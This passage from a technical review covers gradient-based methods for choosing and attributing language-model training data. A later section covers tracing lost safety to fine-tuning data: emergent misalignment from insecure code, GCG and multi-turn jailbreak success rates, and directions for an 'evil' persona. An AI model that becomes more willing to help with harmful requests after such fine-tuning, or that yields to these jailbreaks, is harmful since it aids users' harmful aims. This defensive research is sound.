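They also used a scaling law to predict the benefit for much larger models. The predicted test loss falls by 0.046 for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, but by only 0.013 for a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. They describe the improvement as consistent, and the loss does fall in both cases, but the improvement is much smaller for the larger model.

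### How much do the later effects add?

A comparison on the smallest model tests the parts of the method separately. In every row, the new model has 160 million parameters and accuracy is averaged over the nine tasks.

| How the data was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 43.2% |
| Influence functions | 43.0% |
| PDS, checkpoints from steps 50,000 to 100,000 | 43.4% |
| PDS, only the checkpoint at step 50,000 | 44.0% |
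| PDS, five early checkpoints, one step from each | 44.6% |
| PDS, five early checkpoints, 100 steps from each | 45.0% |

With only one step, the score is the dot product of an example's gradient with the desired gradient one step later. Averaging this score over five checkpoints gives almost the checkpoint version of TracIn with equal learning rates. This one-step version gave 1.4 of the 1.8 points that PDS gained over random selection. Following the effects for another 99 steps added the other 0.4 points, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance variation between training runs.

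The later effects might matter more over more training steps. At the learning rate of 0.008, 100 steps have a combined length of only 0.8, too short for curvatures well below 1 to change the score much. Capturing their effect would require many more steps, and the Hessian product at each step takes a lot of compute.

The choice of checkpoints made a larger difference. PDS gained only 0.2 points when it used late checkpoints. This may also explain why influence functions, which were computed from the finished model, did no better than random selection. Gu and colleagues suggest that the choice of data matters more early in training because the model searches widely then and settles into a nearby minimum later.

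PDS still scores each example separately. Near copies get nearly the same score, so PDS tends to keep all of them or none. Gu and colleagues propose a penalty for similar examples but leave it for future work. They also derived a version for Adam. It needs twice the computation and three times the memory, and it brought no substantial improvement in pilot experiments.

*Data Efficacy for Language Model Training* (2025) also scores examples by how their gradients change during training. An example scores well if its gradient starts large and shrinks substantially, and the method combines this with a measure of quality. Noisy text, whose gradients stay large or unstable, gets a low score. The method can also use the score to order the training data.

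### Choosing data at every step

Another line of work makes the choice during training, using the current gradients. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, draw a pool of candidate texts at every step and train on only some of them. Their score for a candidate is

η u_n·G − η² u_n·Σ u_j, summing over the candidates j already chosen

Here u_n is the candidate's gradient after the optimiser rescales it. The first term is the contribution, adjusted for the optimiser. The second term lowers the score of a text that would push the model in the same direction as the texts already chosen. It resembles the second-order correction in In-Run Data Shapley, but uses the identity matrix instead of the desired loss's Hessian. It therefore penalises all overlap between steps, even in directions where the desired loss is flat and two similar steps would do no harm.

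Wang and colleagues choose texts at random, with better odds for higher scores, rather than simply taking the top scores, because their estimate of G comes from a small batch and is noisy. They estimate G on web documents that resemble the validation questions of their target benchmarks, because the questions themselves gave noisier gradients.

In the OPUS experiments, GPT-2 models were trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with the optimiser Muon, averaged 41.75% accuracy on ten benchmarks with OPUS, compared with 40.29% with random selection. Models trained with OPUS often matched or beat models trained on twice as many tokens. When Qwen3-8B was trained further on scientific text, 0.5 billion selected tokens worked better than the full three billion.

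Selection added only 4.7% to the compute, partly because OPUS scored 512 tokens of each text. The full training sequences for the larger GPT-2 had 6,144 tokens.

### When selection costs more than it saves

In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) ran a broader test and got a less favourable result. They compared step-by-step selection under five optimisers, on models with 124 million and 720 million parameters. At each step they scored twice as many texts as they trained on, and scoring each text took a full forward and backward pass.

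With AdamW and the larger model, selection lowered the loss on five target tasks from 2.995 to 2.891 for the same number of training steps. Selection gave no improvement at that size with Lion, an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each parameter's update. When Fan and colleagues counted every token the model had processed, including those in texts that were scored and then rejected, ordinary training did better than selection with all five optimisers.

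Their theory helps explain why. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The better half of the candidates then has an average score of about m + 0.8s, and a step on this half lowers the desired loss by about that much. But reading the same number of texts would allow two ordinary steps, which together lower the loss by about 2m. Selection therefore does better only if 0.8s is greater than m, which requires the texts to differ a lot in usefulness.

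A larger pool raises the average score of the chosen texts, but with diminishing returns. Choosing the best quarter instead of the best half raises the advantage from 0.8s to about 1.27s, but doubles the number of texts to read. Fan and colleagues prove that the gain per token read is largest when the pool is twice the size of the batch, and results from their experiments with the smaller model also peaked at that size.

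OPUS probably did better because it scored short extracts, so rejecting a text took much less compute. The two studies also differed in model size and in how they estimated G, and Fan and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed. The comparison still shows why training in fewer steps doesn't always save compute.

Fan and colleagues also tried scoring data with one optimiser's rescaling while training with another. When they trained with AdamW, its own scaling worked best, and scores based on a different scaling sometimes gave almost no improvement over random selection. When they trained with a version of Muon, AdamW's scaling and even the plain dot product worked better than Muon's, although Muon's should describe the coming step more accurately. They had replaced Muon's exact scaling with an approximation that needs less computation, which may account for part of the difference.

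*GradAlign* (2026) applies the same approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. It computes a target gradient from a small validation set and trains on the problems whose gradients align best with it. It updates the selection as the model learns, because a problem that helps at one stage may contribute little at the next.

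## Does a high score find the data that taught a behaviour?

People who use gradient scores often want to know where a model learned something. By the Taylor expansion, a high score means that a small step on the training example should lower the desired loss. The expansion predicts how far the loss will fall, but not which feature of the example makes it fall. A high score therefore doesn't show that the example teaches the content the person has in mind, such as a fact or a way of reasoning.

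Suppose the query is a multiple-choice chemistry question whose correct answer is the letter B. A model that tends to reply in full sentences might give each of the four letters a probability of 0.01, so its loss on "B" is about 4.6. Training on history questions with single-letter answers could teach it to reply with a letter. If each letter then has a probability of 0.25, the loss drops by 3.2, to 1.4, although the model has learned no chemistry. If it later learns the chemistry and gives B a probability of 0.9, the loss drops by a further 1.3. A ranking that puts the history questions first correctly reflects their effect on the loss, but it doesn't help someone find the examples that taught the chemistry.

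### Choosing instruction data with LESS

Much of the debate concerns *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, which consists of requests paired with good answers. Given a few examples of a target task, LESS searches a large general pool for training examples with similar gradients:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each. This step uses LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.
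2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every example in the pool, rescale it as Adam would, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Average the gradients of the target examples within each subtask, such as one school subject.
4. Take the cosine between each pool example and each subtask average, weight it by the learning rate, and add up the results over the checkpoints. An example's score is its best result on any subtask.
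5. Train a model on the top 5%.

The first step avoids a circular problem, because the scores are meant to choose the training data but the checkpoints already depend on it. Xia and colleagues use the cosine because an example's gradient is an average over the tokens in its answer, and this average tends to be smaller for long answers. Plain dot products therefore favoured short answers, and models trained on the examples they selected did markedly worse.

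The pool had about 270,000 examples. The targets were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions in nine languages about a given passage) and BBH (reasoning problems). The table gives scores for Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
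| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds data that use the reasoning skills the task needs. For a question in Bengali, BM25 selected Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS selected an English example of answering a question from a passage. This rules out simple language matching. But the English example's answer probably also resembled the Bengali one in form, so this comparison can't show whether the gradients matched on reasoning or on form.

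In the same work, a model with only 14 million parameters was used to choose useful data for much larger models, although it couldn't do the tasks itself. This suggests that the scores pick up something simpler than reasoning.

The link between the score and the loss has held up well. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) sorted a pool of training examples into ten groups by similarity to the target examples and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. When they measured similarity with LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest. The trend was weak or inconsistent when they used hidden states or sentence embeddings, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers.

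A lower loss didn't always mean better answers, as Xia and colleagues had warned. On four of the five tasks, the group closest by sentence embeddings gave better performance than the group closest by LESS, despite a much higher loss. Random selections also often matched the targeted ones when the budget was larger.

### Answer format against task

Benchmarks usually combine one kind of task with one answer format, so a gradient that matches on format and one that matches on content can select the same data. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two in September 2026. They took five benchmarks covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code. They then rewrote the questions from each in seven answer formats, which fell into three classes:

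- true/false and yes/no
- a choice of four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- JSON, a structured data format

This gave 35 datasets, and they used 64 examples from each. They computed gradients on the answers only and left out the parameters that represent individual tokens, so shared answer words couldn't directly produce a match. They then averaged the cosines between examples from each pair of datasets.

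Individual gradients are noisy, so even examples from the same dataset have gradient cosines well below 1. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues divided the average cosine between two datasets by the square root of the product of the average cosines within each dataset. For example, if the averages within the datasets are 0.25 and 0.16 and the average between them is 0.08, the corrected value is 0.08/√(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.4.

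Pairs of datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. For pairs with the same task but different classes of format, it was about zero, no higher than for pairs that shared neither. This order held in models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, across four model families, and from early pretraining checkpoints through to models that had finished instruction tuning.

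The result is strong evidence about kinds of task but weaker evidence about particular facts. Two trivia questions usually concern different facts, so their gradients might not be similar even if gradients encoded facts perfectly. The answers were also very short, and a single letter contains none of the reasoning behind it. A worked solution would give the gradient more content to reflect.

Kim and colleagues also classified the examples that LESS selected and found that the target's own format was overrepresented in each case. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU as in the pool, step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TydiQA.

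These ratios can make the selections seem more uniform than they were. Letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so they were still only about 3% of the MMLU selection. Short answers rose from a quarter of the pool to nearly half of the TydiQA selection. Format clearly affected what LESS chose, but most of the MMLU selection must have scored well for other reasons.

Kim and colleagues dispute the interpretation of LESS but not its benchmark gains, and they accept that data in the right format often improves scores. In the chemistry example, a model that has never learned to answer with a letter needs examples of that format. But the same method may not find relevant knowledge in a pool where every example has the same format, or where the relevant examples have a different one.

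Gradient-based scores reflect more than shared words, however. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. Gradient-based rankings had little in common with rankings by hidden states, embeddings or shared words. The agreement that did exist between the different kinds of method was partly due to shared words and features of the prompts.

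### Making the scores less sensitive to wording

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, October 2026) presents CIGA, a method that tries to reduce the effect of such features. CIGA uses five versions of each target example, with the same content but small changes in wording or layout. For each layer, it measures the average length of the Adam-adjusted gradient and how much the gradient varies between versions. It ranks training examples using only the layer with the best balance of a long gradient and little variation, then combines this ranking with one based on text embeddings.

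To test stability, they selected the top 5% of the pool with each version of the target examples. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. With Llama-2-7B, the average overlap was 58% for CIGA, 48% for LESS and 49% for TracIn. With Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer model, it was 49% for CIGA and 40% for LESS, although LESS had the higher overlap on TydiQA. Choosing a single layer accounted for most of CIGA's improvement, and the text embeddings added less than two percentage points.

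A stable selection isn't necessarily a good one, since a method that ignored the query entirely would have an overlap of 100%. Benchmark accuracy is more useful evidence. Training on CIGA's selections raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 2.1 percentage points over random selection with Llama-2 and by 1.0 with Qwen3, compared with gains of 0.7 and 0.6 for LESS. The benefit over LESS is therefore fairly small on Qwen3, the newer model, and Gu, Pang and Shen don't report it as statistically significant there.

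CIGA also took 21 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 74 for LESS, mainly because it used one checkpoint instead of four. The test varied the wording of the target examples, so it doesn't show whether CIGA would rank examples of the right task above examples with the right answer format in an experiment like that of Kim and colleagues.

### Cancellation and the choice of layers

A dot product is a sum over parameters, so each layer contributes part of the score. A common shortcut keeps only the last layer's part. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes the scores less informative, because many examples push the last layer's parameters in opposite directions and their effects cancel.

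They illustrate the problem with a bias, a number that a model adds to every prediction. Suppose two training examples have targets of 1 and −1, and the model predicts each by adding a shared bias to a weight that only that example uses. The bias and both weights start at zero. When the model trains on both examples together, their gradients for the bias cancel, so the bias stays at zero while each weight moves to its example's target.

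If the query is a copy of the first example, the second example has an initial contribution of −1, all of it from the bias. This is correct for a step on the second example alone, which would raise the query's loss. But the first example cancels this effect during training, so the query ends with a loss of zero with or without the second example. Cancellation can therefore make an example look important when removing it wouldn't change the query's final loss.

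Yeh and colleagues measure cancellation by adding up the lengths of the example gradients for a set of parameters, weighted by the learning rate, and dividing by how far the parameters moved. In a small news classifier, the biases moved about a sixth as far as the weights, although their gradients were slightly longer in total. The biases made up only 102 of more than 21,000 parameters, not counting the word embeddings, but leaving the biases out made the scores better at finding examples whose removal changed a prediction. Later layers also had more cancellation than early ones.

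Yeh and colleagues therefore applied TracIn to the first layer, the word embeddings, where each word has its own parameters. A text's gradient is zero for every word it doesn't contain, so only words that appear in both texts contribute to the dot product. Each word's gradient also depends on context, because it passes back through the whole network, so the score reflects more than matching words. In one example, the gradients for "not" were similar in two ordinary negative sentences but almost unrelated when one sentence used "not only".

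They tested the scores by removing a query's top proponents and retraining. On a dataset of toxic comments, they removed between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training examples and retrained ten times for each number removed. On average, the model's output for the correct class fell by 0.100 with the word-embedding scores and by 0.013 with the last-layer scores. On news articles, it fell by 0.166 and 0.021. Removing ten examples chosen by word embeddings had more effect than removing 100 chosen by the last layer.

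When Yeh and colleagues restricted the candidates to comments with very little word overlap, the falls were much smaller, at 0.018 and 0.006. The remaining connection came from common words, punctuation, and the special markers at the start and end of every text. Shared words therefore explain much, but not all, of the method's success. Yeh and colleagues claim their finding about the last layer only for classifiers in which the whole network is trained, not for models that generate text.

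Later studies disagree about which layers to use. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) added errors to training data for language models of up to seven billion parameters, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained the models. Middle attention layers gave the best results, and the amount of cancellation in a layer did not reliably indicate which layers to use. CIGA also used middle layers.

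But *LESSER* (2026) found that gradients from the output layer alone chose fine-tuning data about as well as LESS. Higher scores went with larger drops in the query's loss in 19 of 20 model-task combinations, though somewhat less strongly than for LESS. The best layer probably depends on whether the aim is to lower a loss, find errors or explain a particular prediction.

### Tracing a loss of safety to training data

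Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples responsible. They used harmful replies as the queries, so a positive score means that training on the example makes such replies more likely.

Their score, SimpleLoRIF, is a dot product of compressed gradients from the last four blocks of the network, with no correction for curvature. They first tried it on emergent misalignment. The training data were 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and the queries were harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Insecure examples therefore tend to score higher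 in both models, but in Qwen the tendency is too weak to identify individual examples reliably.

The larger test used Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Reddy and colleagues scored every example against about 43,000 unsafe replies, removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained new models on the rest. They compared this with training on everything and with three other ways of removing 20%. The first removed examples at random, the second removed those that a language model had rated least safe, and the third used an earlier gradient method by He and colleagues, which subtracts an example's similarity to safe replies from its similarity to harmful ones.

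The table shows the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded, averaged over three random seeds. GCG adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Removal by language model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| He and colleagues' method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
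| SimpleLoRIF | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SimpleLoRIF also did best against an attack that spreads a harmful request across a conversation, lowering the attack's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with training on all the data. The models' other abilities mostly stayed about the same. Retraining therefore confirmed the scores for the removed examples as a group. All the gradients came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the scores were still useful for other model families and for a model more than ten times as large.

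It is less clear what the removed examples had taught. Programming errors and requests to "write a Python function" were more common among them in some parts of the collection, but Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive. They did not remove each type of example separately and retrain, so any of these patterns could be a side effect of something else.

The filter also removed 39% of a subset called WildJailbreak, about twice the overall rate. The removed examples included some short refusals of harmful requests, which presumably teach the opposite of the behaviour the team wanted to trace. These refusals may have scored highly because they share a topic with the harmful replies.

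An example's influence also depends on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the worst examples for one model aren't necessarily the worst for another.

### Replacing the query's loss with a concept

Some of these problems may come from the desired loss and not from the dot product. In the chemistry example, we could use a loss that considers only the four letters and divides the probability of B by their total. That loss is 1.4 when each letter has a probability of 0.01 and is still 1.4 when each has a probability of 0.25. Learning to answer with a letter no longer lowers it, but learning the chemistry does. (Sindlinger and colleagues' subtraction of an incorrect sentence's score from a correct one's has a similar effect.)

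Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, go further and remove the query's loss altogether. A network processes a text as lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in these lists correspond to recognisable traits, such as an "evil" persona. Let a be the activations at one layer for a query, and v the direction for a trait. The strength of the trait is v·a. In the terms used here, they set the desired loss to

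L = −v·a

so a positive score means that training on an example strengthens the trait. The rest of the influence function stays the same, including the inverse Hessian, which they approximate with EK-FAC. Replacing the Hessian with the identity gives an ordinary gradient dot product with a different G.

They compared the two versions on four datasets: bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions and mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and had another language model rate how evil its replies were. The concept version did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Both versions used the same training gradients and the same type of curvature correction, so this is good evidence that the choice of desired loss matters.

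The ordinary loss includes every word of a reply, even those incidental to the behaviour, so it can lead influence functions to the wrong training data. In one query, the model's reply encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions retrieved training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept version retrieved data about crime, conspiracy theories and oppression.

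Kowal and colleagues also derived faster scores that need no gradients. The simplest takes the dot product of v with the activations for a training example, and runs about 20 times as fast as influence functions. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the training examples had little obvious connection to the trait, but it gave the best overall results on a real collection of conversations. Training on only the safest 5% of that data gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of it, and lowered the evil rating from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

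All of these methods need someone to name the trait in advance and find a direction that represents it. If that direction also responds to a topic or writing style, the scores will too.
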